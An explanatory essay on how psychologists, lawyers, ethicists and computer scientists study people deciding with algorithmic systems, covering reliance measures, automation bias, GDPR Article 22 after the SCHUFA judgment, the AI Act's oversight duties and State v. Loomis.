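# People deciding about, by and together with algorithmic systems: how psychology, law, ethics and computer science study it

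## Three relations between people and algorithmic systems, and how they are measured

An algorithmic decision-making (ADM) system is software that turns data about a case into a score, a recommendation or a decision. Banks use ADM systems to assess loan applications, and employers and universities use them to choose among applicants. *Machine Decision-making in the criminal justice system* (Yeung and Vidina, 2019) lists prosecution, bail, parole and sentencing among the decisions that these systems inform, mostly in the United States and increasingly in Britain. In many of these settings a person reads the output, and psychologists, lawyers, ethicists and computer scientists have all tried to establish what that person does with it.

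A bail hearing can involve three relations between people and an algorithmic system. Before the hearing, people decide *about* the system when they choose a risk assessment instrument (a tool that scores how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date), buy it from a particular firm, and set the cutoff between "medium" and "high" risk. They decide *by* the system when they let it classify defendants from their records and answers, with nobody applying the rule by hand. The judge decides *together with* the system when she has a few minutes to consider the charge, the defendant's record and the tool's "high" rating, and orders detention. The decision is legally hers, but she might not have reached it without the rating.

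The three prepositions come from a research project funded by the German Volkswagen Foundation. The foundation's grant record, *Deciding about, by, and together with algorithmic decision making systems*, lists 1,752,800 euros and a term from 1 March 2019 to 30 September 2023. Five people led the work, according to TU Kaiserslautern, where two of them held chairs. Anja Achtziger is a social and economic psychologist in Friedrichshafen. Wolfgang Schulz is a lawyer and media researcher in Hamburg, and Karen Yeung, in Birmingham, works between law, ethics and informatics. The two in Kaiserslautern were the computer scientist Katharina Zweig and Georg Wenzelburger, who led the political science. He and his colleagues set out to inventory every algorithmic decision making system in the criminal justice of the US states and to explain why some states use more of them than others.

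The Volkswagen Foundation's *Five Projects Approved in "Artificial Intelligence" Funding Initiative* describes a team's plan to compare how humans alone make decisions about other humans, how ADM systems alone make the same decisions, and how humans make them with ADM systems. The team would also study how a polity decides whether and how to use such systems. Researchers need to observe judges both with and without a tool's scores to learn how the scores change their decisions, which the tool's accuracy alone does not show.

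Yeung and Vidina explain that criminal justice suited the plan because courts already use many such tools at many points, the stakes for the defendant are high, and lawyers have thought for centuries about how one person should judge another. They add that these decisions are notoriously hard because the legal standards are imprecise and keep changing. The team hoped to produce guidelines on when humans should decide, when machines could support them, and when machines alone would do best.

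### What a good decision is

The team had to agree on what makes one decision better than another before it could compare them, and the disciplines answer that question differently. Blage reports in *Sentencing with the aid of algorithms* that the researchers spent their first meeting checking whether their terms suited everybody, and that Achtziger recalled the central question as "What actually constitutes a good decision?"

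Zweig judges a decision procedure by its errors. The makers of a tool that sorts defendants have to set a threshold. If they set it low, more people who would never have offended go to jail as a precaution; if they set it high, more people who will offend go free. Zweig told Blage that programmers can build the software either way and that society has to say which it wants. For a computer scientist, then, a good decision procedure has known error rates that match a target, and the choice of target lies outside computer science.

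Achtziger looks at how a person arrived at a decision. She says people sort others by stereotype because the world would otherwise overwhelm them. She wanted to find out which goals and motives drive human decision-makers and whether these could be transferred to algorithms. On this view, a correct decision may still be a poor one if the judge based it on the defendant's neighbourhood and never considered his record.

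The lawyers on the team asked whether the procedure was lawful. Schulz considered this under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial, and Yeung considered it under states' duty to respect human rights and the rule of law. Even perfect accuracy would not settle either question. For example, a trial is unfair if the defendant had no chance to answer the case against him, even if he is guilty.

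Ethics had no leader of its own on the project, although Zweig raised ethical questions in the interview (what justice is, what revenge is, and what punishment should achieve). Many ethicists would say that a good decision is one that somebody can justify to the person who has to live with it, but they disagree about what that justification needs.

These answers can conflict in a single case. Suppose the man whom the judge detained would have missed his hearing. The computer scientist counts the decision as a success. The lawyer may count it as a violation because nobody let the man challenge the score, and the psychologist wants to know whether the judge read past the first line of the form. Most experiments reasonably use the computer scientist's sense of "right" because researchers can count it, and every percentage of correct decisions they report depends on that choice.

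### Deference, steering and shared decisions

The judge could have come to sign the order in several ways. She may have had no view of her own, or dropped the one she had, and adopted the class on the form. This is deference: adopting a system's output in place of one's own judgement. Or the word "high" may have changed how she read the file, so that two old missed appointments began to look like a pattern. This is steering, a system's influence on what a person believes, prefers or chooses, whether or not the person notices it. Or she may have weighed the score against his steady job and the sister who had come to court to vouch for him, known that she could release him, and decided not to. This is a shared decision, to which a person and a system both contribute and whose result the person can change.

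One event can involve more than one of these relations. If the score influenced how she read the file and she then weighed everything carefully, the decision was shared, but the score also steered her. Her report that she had weighed everything would be sincere and accurate.

One of these relations can also occur without another. An overworked benefits officer may approve a recommendation he privately thinks is mistaken because an override (a decision that departs from the system's recommendation) requires an extra form. He defers without changing his beliefs. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, distinguishes trust, which is a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, from reliance, which is acting on that party's advice. Earlier research has found that some people accept advice despite reservations about the system. Conversely,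 a judge may reject a recommendation to detain but still set bail higher than she would have without seeing it.

The way the output is presented to the judge makes some of these accounts more likely than others. Zweig points out that a judge who sees only the class cannot tell a defendant at the bottom of "high" from one at the top, so she has little to weigh. Schulz suspects that judges tend to accept a single proposal, leaving the decision to the system, but would compare several proposals shown side by side. Both are conjectures that an experiment could test.

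Separating deference from steering in data takes some care. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people online to judge from ten symptoms whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants answered, saw an AI system's advice, and answered again. They worked with two versions of the system, one of which was trained on data with too many dengue cases. The researchers had planned to look at changes between the first and second answers. They then noticed that repeated use of the system might also be affecting the first answers, so they added each case's position in the sequence to their analysis. A switch after advice may be deference, but a drift in first answers over many cases is steering, because people gave those answers before seeing any advice on that patient. With 46 participants and an analysis added after the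 team had registered its plan, the study is thin evidence on the size of any drift, but its design shows how to look for it with only one more variable in the data.

### What each discipline counts as evidence

The publication list of the project, nicknamed FATAL4JUSTICE?, illustrates how differently the fields work. It includes legal analyses of pretrial tools in the United States, a survey of citizens' views by political scientists and psychologists (discussed further in the section on surveys), work on testing ADM systems from the outside, studies of why politicians adopt or drop such systems, and a comic about AI in court.

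Lawyers argue from statutes, treaties, judgments and the principles that connect them. A single provision can settle a question, and sample size is irrelevant. Their evidence can include a tool's technical design. *How do 'technical' design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools* (Yeung and Harkens, 2023) treats the choices of a tool's builders as matters of public law, although the builders may think of them as engineering. One example is where to put the line between "medium" and "high".

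Ethicists also work by argument. They state a principle, test it on cases, and revise either the principle or their judgment about the case when the two conflict. They use facts as premises. For example, someone who believes that judges owe defendants reasons of their own will not change her mind because a tool turns out to be accurate. But she does need to know whether judges who see the tool's scores still form their own reasons, and she cannot learn that through argument.

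Psychologists prefer evidence from experiments, in which a researcher varies one thing at random, holds the rest constant and observes what people do. The University of Münster's *The opportunities and limitations of automated decision-making in criminal proceedings* describes a legal and psychological project on AI in the criminal courts, which plans a series of studies with judges, with defendants and their lawyers, and with uninvolved members of the public. The researchers worry that some judges will refuse to use a useful tool and that others, under a heavy workload, will trust it too much. Separate legal work packages examine what the German constitution, the code of criminal procedure and European human rights law require, and a technical one examines whether anybody can trace how a machine-learning system reached its recommendation.

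That last question is the kind computer scientists ask. To answer it, they examine the system's error rates on past cases, the outputs it returns when a tester slightly changes the inputs, and the record of how its makers built it. These tests can measure the system precisely without showing how it performs when a judge uses it.

Problems arise when evidence from one field is used to answer another field's questions. A statute may require a human to make the final decision, but that is not evidence of what humans do. Likewise, an experiment in which students follow advice half the time does not help a court decide whether following it was lawful. The team sometimes wrote across fields. *The rise of AI-based decision-making tools in the criminal justice system* (Harkens, Yeung and colleagues, 2020), by nine authors from all the project's fields, sets out for judges the tools' benefits and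 drawbacks and the risks to judicial integrity.

### Weight of advice

Where a decision is a number (a sum of money, a probability, months in prison), psychologists have a simple measure of how far advice moves somebody. They ask for a first estimate, show the advice, and ask for a final estimate. Then

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

A person who starts at 40, reads advice of 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of advice of (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. Moving away from the advice gives a negative value, and overshooting it gives a value above 1. If the advice equals the first estimate, the measure is undefined. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of the field, prints the fraction upside down in an appendix, which would give the person in the example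 a score of 2 and cause a division by zero for anyone who ignores the advice.

Weight of advice was in use before it was applied to machines, and most of the experiments behind it used human advisers. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. It found that people move 32% of the way towards an adviser when the experimenter's description suggests poor advice, 37% when the description is neutral, and 48% when it suggests expertise. If two estimates are independent and about equally good, their average tends to be more accurate than either, so the natural benchmark is a weight of 0.5, and people usually fall short of it. The benchmark is higher when the adviser is much better than the person deciding, and lower when the adviser is bad.

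An average weight can also hide what people did. A judge who ignores the advice in seven cases out of ten and copies it in the other three has a mean weight of 0.3, and so does a judge who moves three tenths of the way toward the advice every time. The first judge decided alone seven times and deferred three times, while the second shared all ten decisions. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, designed their study to avoid this problem. Their 89 participants estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a moving pattern, saw a machine's estimate, and answered again, over enough rounds for the researchers to fit each person separately. Some participants trusted distant recommendations less and some trusted them more, but for most a plain average of the two numbers described their behaviour best. The task was easy to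 understand and had no real consequences, so it remains unclear whether judges average in the same way.

With more than one adviser, the same idea gives a weight for each source. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), forecasters saw recommendations from an "enterprise" and a "personal" AI system. The weights fitted to their final forecasts were 0.35 on their own first forecast, 0.37 on the enterprise system and 0.28 on the personal one. The decision was shared in the sense that no single source had a majority of the weight, although the two systems together had nearly two thirds.

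All of these weights can overstate the influence of advice. People may revise an estimate simply because somebody asks them to look again, and any movement towards the advice is then counted as its effect. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, avoided this problem by randomising which advice people received. They had 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products, then showed each of them one of two AI-generated portfolios, aggressive or conservative, and let them revise. They placed every final portfolio on a line with the conservative recommendation at 0 and the aggressive one at 1. The two groups' average positions differed by about 0.37, which means that about 37% of the difference in advice ended up in people's choices.

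The individual figures fit that result fairly well. Eighty-one per cent of participants revised their portfolios, and those who did made about half of the suggested change, so average pass-through across all participants was roughly 0.4. The group that received the aggressive advice held riskier portfolios with higher expected returns, but the researchers detected no difference in return per unit of risk. By that measure, the advice influenced participants without detectably helping them. Pass-through captures both deference and steering without separating them, but it does establish that the content of the advice caused the difference in portfolios. The balance was hypothetical, though a bonus depended on performance, and each person saw one recommendation once.

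### Over-reliance and under-reliance in 100 cases

A judge must either detain a defendant or not, and for yes/no decisions like this researchers count cases. Most confusion about "reliance" begins with how they count, as an invented example can show. A judge and a tool each predict whether 100 defendants will miss a court date, and the true outcome is later known for every defendant. (This doesn't happen in real courts, a difficulty that belongs with the discussion of field studies.) The tool is right in 80 cases and the judge, working alone, in 70. She then sees the tool's predictions and may change her answers. Where the two differ, she switches half the time.

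| Who was right at first | Cases | Judge switches to the tool's answer | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 58 | 0 | 58 |
| Only the tool | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| Only the judge | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Neither | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 17 | 75 |

On a yes/no question, the judge and the tool give the same answer whenever both are right or both are wrong. They therefore agree from the start in 58 + 8 = 66 cases, and only the other 34 can show whether the tool's prediction changed her answer. Over-reliance means following wrong advice when one's own answer was right, which happened in 6 of the 12 cases where it could (50%). Under-reliance means rejecting right advice when one's own answer was wrong, which happened in 11 of 22 cases (also 50%).

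Her final score is 75. If she switches in a share *a* of the 22 cases and a share *b* of the 12, she ends with 70 + 22*a* − 12*b* right answers. Here *a* and *b* are equal, so she cannot tell good advice from bad, and she would do as well on average by tossing a coin at every disagreement. She improves on her own 70 only because the tool is right more often than she is when they differ. To beat the tool's 80 as well, which researchers call synergy, she would have to switch much more readily when the tool is right than when it is wrong. Experiments on joint performance examine whether people do this.

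Now suppose that an administrator has only the final decisions and finds that the judge agreed with the tool in 83 cases out of 100 (the original 66 plus the 17 switches). This figure alone doesn't show that she defers to the tool, because she would have matched it in 66 cases without seeing it. Independent agreement can be even higher. If another judge is also right in 70 cases, and all 70 are among the 80 that the tool gets right, the two are right together 70 times and wrong together 20 times. They agree in 90 cases, even if this judge never sees the tool's output. The administrator could also mistake deference for independent agreement, because a judge who approves every recommendation without reading the files produces the same final decisions as one who reads every file and happens to concur.

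To measure reliance, a researcher needs the answer that the person would have given without the tool. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance so that the person must be able to make their own prediction. A researcher who has that prediction can compare the final decisions with those of the person alone, the system alone, and the best possible combination of the two. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot infer reliance in a single case when the person's first answer already agrees with the advice.

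Even researchers who have the first answers count in different ways. Raees and Papangelis searched for studies that measure whether people rely on AI when they should, found 22, and sorted their definitions. Applied to the judge in the table, the main ones give these results:

| Rule for counting | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the cases where that mistake was possible | 6 of 12 (50%) | 11 of 22 (50%) |
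| Share of all first disagreements | 6 of 34 (18%) | 11 of 34 (32%) |
| Share of all wrong, or all right, advice, going by final answers only | 14 of 20 (70%) | 11 of 80 (14%) |

The same judge over-relies in 18%, 50% or 70% of cases depending on the rule, so somebody who compares two studies without checking the denominators may mistake a difference in arithmetic for a difference between populations. The last rule is the weakest because it counts as over-reliance the eight cases in which she had made the tool's mistake herself before she saw its answer. The first is preferable because each of its percentages measures one simple thing, and "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" should be understood in that sense unless a study defines them differently.

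Whatever the rule, reliance on right advice and on wrong advice should be reported separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI system's advice raised appropriate reliance overall, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without (40.0%), and the explanations made them more likely to follow the advice by much the same amount whether it was right or wrong. In the table above, a judge who became ten percentage points more likely to switch to the advice in every disagreement would gain 2.2 right answers and lose 1.2, so her score would rise by a point even though she was no better at spotting a bad prediction.

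Asking people for an answer before showing them the advice may affect how they use it, because they may defend an answer they have already committed to. A judge who finds the score at the front of the file has no first answer to defend and may never form one. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review had people decide, see the advice and decide again, and 20 relied on lay people, mostly online workers. Asking people afterwards how much they trusted the system can't replace this method, because, as Love and colleagues note, people's reported trust in a machine sometimes differs widely from how they use its advice.

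Some decisions have no right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* makes this point about personal and moral advice, and much of sentencing is similar. If a tool recommends five years and the judge moves from three years to four, her weight of advice is 0.5. But this doesn't show whether she over-relied on the tool, because there is no correct sentence to compare hers with.

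## What the law assumes about the human in the decision

Lawyers interpret a rule by starting with its words, then considering the surrounding provisions and the rule's purpose, and looking for judgments that have settled doubtful points. But many rules achieve their purpose only if people behave in a certain way. For example, a right to have a person review an automated refusal gives little protection if reviewers never change the result. Lawyers can identify such assumptions by asking what would have to be true of people for the rule to work, but they need other methods to find out whether the assumptions are true.

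### A credit score as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Safeguards are required even then. Under the contract and consent exceptions, they must include at least the chance to obtain human intervention, express one's point of view and contest the decision. A separate 2016 directive covers police and criminal courts, including judges who use risk scores, and its Article 11 contains a similar rule.

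The word "solely" seems to exclude any decision in which a person takes part. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered that reading in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely consumers are to repay debts and passes the scores to its business partners. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its partners made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU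 whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word in Article 22 broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Everyone agreed that the calculation was automated profiling. The remaining question was whether the score, as opposed to the lender's refusal, significantly affected the applicant. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that when a consumer applies for a loan with an insufficient score, the bank refuses "in almost all cases". The score therefore played "a determining role", and the Court treated it as the decision.

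The Court found that the purpose of the rule supported this result. If only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it generally does not know how SCHUFA arrives at a score. Companies could then escape Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The Court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not the person concerned objects. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies, and the Wiesbaden court doubted that the German statute on scoring provided one.

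### How strongly is "strongly"?

The ruling covers cases in which a third party "draws strongly" on the score, a phrase that came from the Wiesbaden court's question. "A determining role" is the CJEU's own wording. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, paraphrase the test as whether the final decision was "decisively based" on the automated one, even where the person responsible had real power to decide. These are different tests, because a loan officer can draw strongly on both a score and the applicant's income, so that neither determines the result. As a commentator on Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, treating the score as a decision depends on a factual finding, and a different finding about another lender could produce a different legal answer.

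That makes "draws strongly" something psychologists can measure. The finding in Wiesbaden was about agreement between low scores and refusals, but as the judge with 83 matching decisions showed in the previous section, agreement doesn't reveal how much a score influenced the decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 95 out of 100 applicants with low scores. If its officers would have refused 90 of them anyway because of their income and debts, the score accounts for five refusals. If they would have refused only 40, it accounts for 55. The bank's records would look the same in either case. A researcher could tell the two cases apart by giving officers past applications, showing the score on a random half of them, and comparing the refusal rates.

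The judgment doesn't settle which of these numbers matters. The Court accepted evidence of agreement, but "a determining role" is a claim about cause, and in the first bank the score determines very little. The Court's worry about gaps in protection applies most to the second bank, where the officers could not give applicants the real reason for most refusals. Even when the right number is known, someone still has to decide whether 55 in 100 counts as "strongly", which no experiment can do. Lenders may have to collect such evidence themselves, because the GDPR requires the organisation in charge of the data to be able to show that it processes them lawfully.

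Article 22 could still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, which is how the Court read it in the SCHUFA case. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the first compromise draft from the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop that change. The Council agreed its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists amendments on identifiable persons, research, sensitive data and breach notices, but none to Article 22.

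Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has a position, as Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) noted on 24 November. Article 22 was therefore unchanged at the start of December 2026, and the Court's broad reading of "decision" still applied. According to Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026), a European Trade Union Institute study concludes that the Commission's version would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have used GDPR access requests to defend their rights at work.

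### Decisions that are human on paper

Shortly before the SCHUFA judgment, Ruschemeier, a German scholar of public law, criticised the distinction on which Article 22 rests. In *The Problem of the Automation Bias in the Public Sector* (2023) she argued that the law regulates fully automated decisions and treats all others as human if a person was involved at any stage. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output even against contrary evidence, undermines that distinction. Her example is software that suggests job placements to an employment officer. Handling a long series of similar cases, as he does, raises the risk of automation bias. If he routinely approves the suggestions, the jobseeker gets what the software proposed, but the law still treats the decision as his.

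Scale makes this worse, because a flaw in the software affects the clients of every officer who follows it, whereas a prejudiced officer affects only his own. Ruschemeier calls this a leverage effect. She and Lukas Hondrich have studied the question in a project that combines law, psychology and the ethics of work. The University of Hagen's *Automation Bias as a Legal Problem* (2024), which describes the project, reports that expertise and experience do not protect people from the bias. The two researchers want organisations, managers and clerical staff to know about the risk. They also see existing legal ideas, such as quality assurance and the protection of fundamental rights through procedure, as a starting point.

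The SCHUFA judgment resolves part of this criticism, since a score can now count as an automated decision even if a bank employee signs the refusal. How far this applies to public offices is less clear. The Court was concerned about a situation with three parties, one of which held information that the others lacked. An employment office that runs its own software and employs the officer can't say that another company holds the information. But the Court's main argument, that a score with a determining role is itself a decision, does not depend on who owns the software, and Laux and Ruschemeier read it broadly.

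Their case also depends on a psychological premise, that some officials defer to machines often enough that a signature no longer shows who decided. That premise is enough to make the legal category unreliable, and a single office where staff approve everything would support it. The case doesn't need the stronger premise that people generally defer to machines, about which experiments disagree, as the section on deference explains.

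### The AI Act and its one named bias

The EU's AI Act assumes that a person will supervise "high-risk" AI systems and regulates the conditions of that supervision. High-risk systems include many of those used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The Commission estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the European market would be high-risk.

Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which means monitoring it and intervening to reduce the harm it may do. Under Article 14(4)(b), the provider must also enable these people to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26(2), the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,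 training, authority and support.

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias. They found little in the legislative history to explain the reference, which was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021. In an opinion, Parliament cited experiments in which people trusted a machine more than their own judgement, but that passage was not included in the recitals, the Act's explanatory preamble. The text mentions no other bias, so it leaves out algorithm aversion, which leads people to reject advice that would have improved their results.

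The Act's division of duties fits the psychology of automation bias badly. When an asylum office buys a system for assessing applications, the provider can change the screen and write the instructions, but the office decides how many files each caseworker gets, how much training they receive and whether anyone holds them accountable for mistakes. Research links all of these to automation bias, along with tiredness and task difficulty. Yet the Act mentions the bias only in the provider's duties, and a provider might conclude that a warning in the manual is enough.

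Laux and Ruschemeier reject that conclusion. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so in their view a provider who never checks whether a warning works has not met the requirement. They also argue for reading Article 26 together with Article 14, which would oblige deployers to raise awareness of the causes they control. They call this reading possible and plausible, and such caution is fair because Article 26 itself doesn't mention automation bias. They propose that harmonised standards, the technical specifications that help companies comply with the Act, refer to current research on the bias. A standard could contain a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. Testing each oversight arrangement experimentally might be better still, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies would prescribe anything so expensive for every high-risk system.

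Under Article 6(3), a system on the high-risk list is exempt from these duties if its provider concludes by self-assessment that it poses no significant risk. One of the conditions covers a system that is not meant to replace or influence a "previously completed human assessment, without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can affect people who use a system only for support, and that it is unclear how anyone would prove that a system had no influence. Having the caseworker record an assessment before the software runs would partly address this, although regular use of the software may influence those first assessments too.

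These duties were to start in August 2026 but have been postponed. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explained that the EU separated the AI amendments from the rest of the Omnibus because time to extend the deadline was running out. Member states' representatives confirmed a compromise on 13 May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, and the EU adopted it on 29 June. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as asylum and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay gives researchers more than a year to record how caseworkers treat recommendations before the duties begin. Without that baseline, it will be hard to tell whether Article 14 has changed anything.

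### Proof in a single case

A breach of Article 14 can lead to a substantial fine, so somebody may eventually have to prove one. Awareness is an internal state, but courts regularly infer internal states, for example when they decide whether a defendant acted with intent. Laux and Ruschemeier see a greater difficulty in the fact that establishing a bias takes many observations, while a lawsuit usually concerns one decision or a handful.

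The invented judge from the previous section finally agreed with 14 wrong predictions, but she had adopted only six of them from the tool. If a defendant can show only that the tool was wrong and that the judge agreed with it, the probability that she over-relied on it is therefore 43%. He would lose in a civil court that asks whether a claim is more likely true than not. If the file contained her first answer, he could check whether she had adopted the prediction from the tool.

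Laux and Ruschemeier consider other kinds of evidence. Experts could re-enact the decision under controlled conditions, but that would be slow and expensive. Psychologists might one day develop a standard test of a person's susceptibility, but the precedent is discouraging, because they still dispute how well the Implicit Association Test, a measure of unconscious associations, predicts behaviour. The most practical option for now is an expert witness who examines the working conditions, such as what the provider told staff about the bias and how much attention the time stamps suggest they gave each file. An official who approved 40 long files in ten minutes, for example, would need to explain how they had reviewed them. This kind of evidence exists only if the system keeps proper logs, so the Act's rules on documentation and record-keeping may matter more in court than its rule on awareness.

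Judging whether a reviewer relied too much on a system also requires knowing what the right decision would have been. In an example Laux and Ruschemeier borrow from research on hiring, a provider declares its system fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the provider's own rule. The employer's reviewer may look at the seven files and still think the selection fair. EU discrimination law relies less on fixed ratios than on context, and the reviewer has to follow the law. If she lets the list stand, one can call that over-reliance only after deciding whose definition of fairness applies. For court judgments, the two lawyers go further and argue that no standard of correctness exists outside legal procedure, so a verdict can be checked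 only through another proceeding.

An organisation can comply fully with the AI Act and still break the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the AI Act concerns how the provider and the deployer set up oversight, while Article 22 of the GDPR, after SCHUFA, concerns how the score affected the outcome. A bank could train its loan officers, warn them about automation bias and give them authority to disagree with the score, but if they still refused nearly everyone with a low score, the score might well count as the decision.

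### Duties without proof of an average effect

Psychologists may find this part of the law odd, because the evidence for automation bias is mixed. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments in which people were no more likely to follow a number from an algorithm than the same number from a human expert. If studies of public officials kept finding no over-reliance on average, Article 14 would seem to address a problem that does not exist.

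A lawyer can reply that the duty never depended on how people behave on average. Article 14 refers to a *possible* tendency, which most people need not show. The law often guards against a risk without asking how frequently it occurs. In 1852, in *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal*, the House of Lords set aside a decree by the Lord Chancellor because he owned shares in the company that had won, although the judges did not think the shares had influenced him. The rule protects each litigant's claim to a judge with no stake in the case, and Article 14 could be supported by a similar claim to have a person really decide.

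In a related reading, Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that by naming only automation bias, the Act may reflect a choice to tolerate human mistakes as long as they don't shift decision-making power to the machine. It would then be less of a problem for an official to wrongly overrule the system than to wrongly obey it. Evidence about accuracy could not refute that choice, because the choice is about who should hold power. Ethicists argue both for and against it.

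This reply justifies a duty, but it does not show which measures satisfy it. Article 14 asks for effective oversight and proportionate means, and judging either requires knowing what the means do. A warning that makes caseworkers distrust every recommendation could deprive some applicants of a correct decision, and those applicants have rights too. Laux and Ruschemeier mention this risk of overcorrection and add that the Act gives providers a reason to design for it. So a legislator may require protection against over-reliance before anyone has measured it, but then needs the measurements to tell useful safeguards from harmful ones.

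### Officials who adopt an output

Older law already deals with officials who let somebody else decide. In England, people can challenge a public authority's decision by judicial review, in which a court examines whether the authority acted lawfully. Kazim and Tomlinson found several existing grounds for such a challenge that might apply to automation bias, although no court had yet used them for that purpose. Officials must take relevant considerations into account, which they fail to do if they look only at a score. They may not "fetter" their discretion by following a fixed rule without considering the case. They must also make reasonable inquiries into the facts.

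In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a case on fettering discretion, the housing minister had to decide on an application to extract gravel from farmland. He refused it under a policy of allowing such extraction only if the agriculture minister did not object, and the court quashed the decision because he had in effect let his colleague make it. An official who never departs from a risk score lets software make the decision in much the same way. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024) adds a second objection to relying on software this way. Parliament gives a power to a minister and the minister's department, and someone who uncritically follows a private developer's program may be delegating that power to a company that has no right to it.

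Some of these claims would be fairly simple. If a benefits officer refuses an application and ignores a doctor's letter because the screen shows "fit for work", the applicant can point to the letter, and the court doesn't need to know why the officer overlooked it. Kazim and Tomlinson expect far more difficulty where the claim depends on the bias itself, for example where a triage system flags some cases as high risk and every flagged person receives an adverse decision. Officials rarely admit that they follow the computer. The pattern is more likely to show up in administrative data, but the authority may not collect them in enough detail or publish them. Even with such data, the court would have trouble telling bias from independent agreement, since the flagged cases may simply be the weak ones.

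A claimant who succeeds in judicial review usually wins only a new decision by the authority, perhaps made by the same official with the same software. There have been few cases so far. Zerilli and colleagues looked at policing, immigration, welfare and healthcare in France, Germany, the United States, India, Australia and Canada, and found that questions of fair procedure arising from automation bias had not been a major concern in any of these countries. They expect more lawsuits.

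### Written warnings in Wisconsin

The best-known judgment on risk scores in a criminal court comes from the United States. In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, after prosecutors had linked him to a drive-by shooting. His presentence report contained scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment instrument, which rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the assessment when sentencing Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this had violated his right to due process because he could not examine how the company calculated the scores, and because the scores described groups rather than him individually and took his sex into account.

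In *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and set conditions for using COMPAS scores. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether somebody goes to prison or for how long, and they must name other factors that independently support the sentence. They may use the scores for such matters as whether an offender can safely remain under supervision in the community. Any presentence report with the scores must also carry written warnings that the company treats its method as a trade secret, that the scores rest on group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual, and that nobody had yet checked the tool against Wisconsin's own population. Two further warnings are that researchers have asked in some studies whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and that its makers developed it for decisions by the corrections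 department after sentencing.

The warnings, like the awareness duty in the AI Act, assume that people who know about a weakness will correct for it. But a warning that studies have raised questions about minority offenders gives the judge no figure by which to adjust a score. A warning that led her to ignore a good tool altogether would also satisfy the court's conditions as well as one that made her read its scores carefully. The section on study design describes an experiment that tested the effect of the warnings. Zerilli and colleagues also cite early evidence from simulated trials that telling judges about a tool's low accuracy may counteract some automation bias.

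The court's other safeguard, that judges give independent reasons for a sentence, relies on judges' own accounts of how they decided. The sentencing judge later said he had used COMPAS to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it, and the Supreme Court accepted this. He may well have been right, but he had read the scores before sentencing, and the file contained no earlier sentence to compare.

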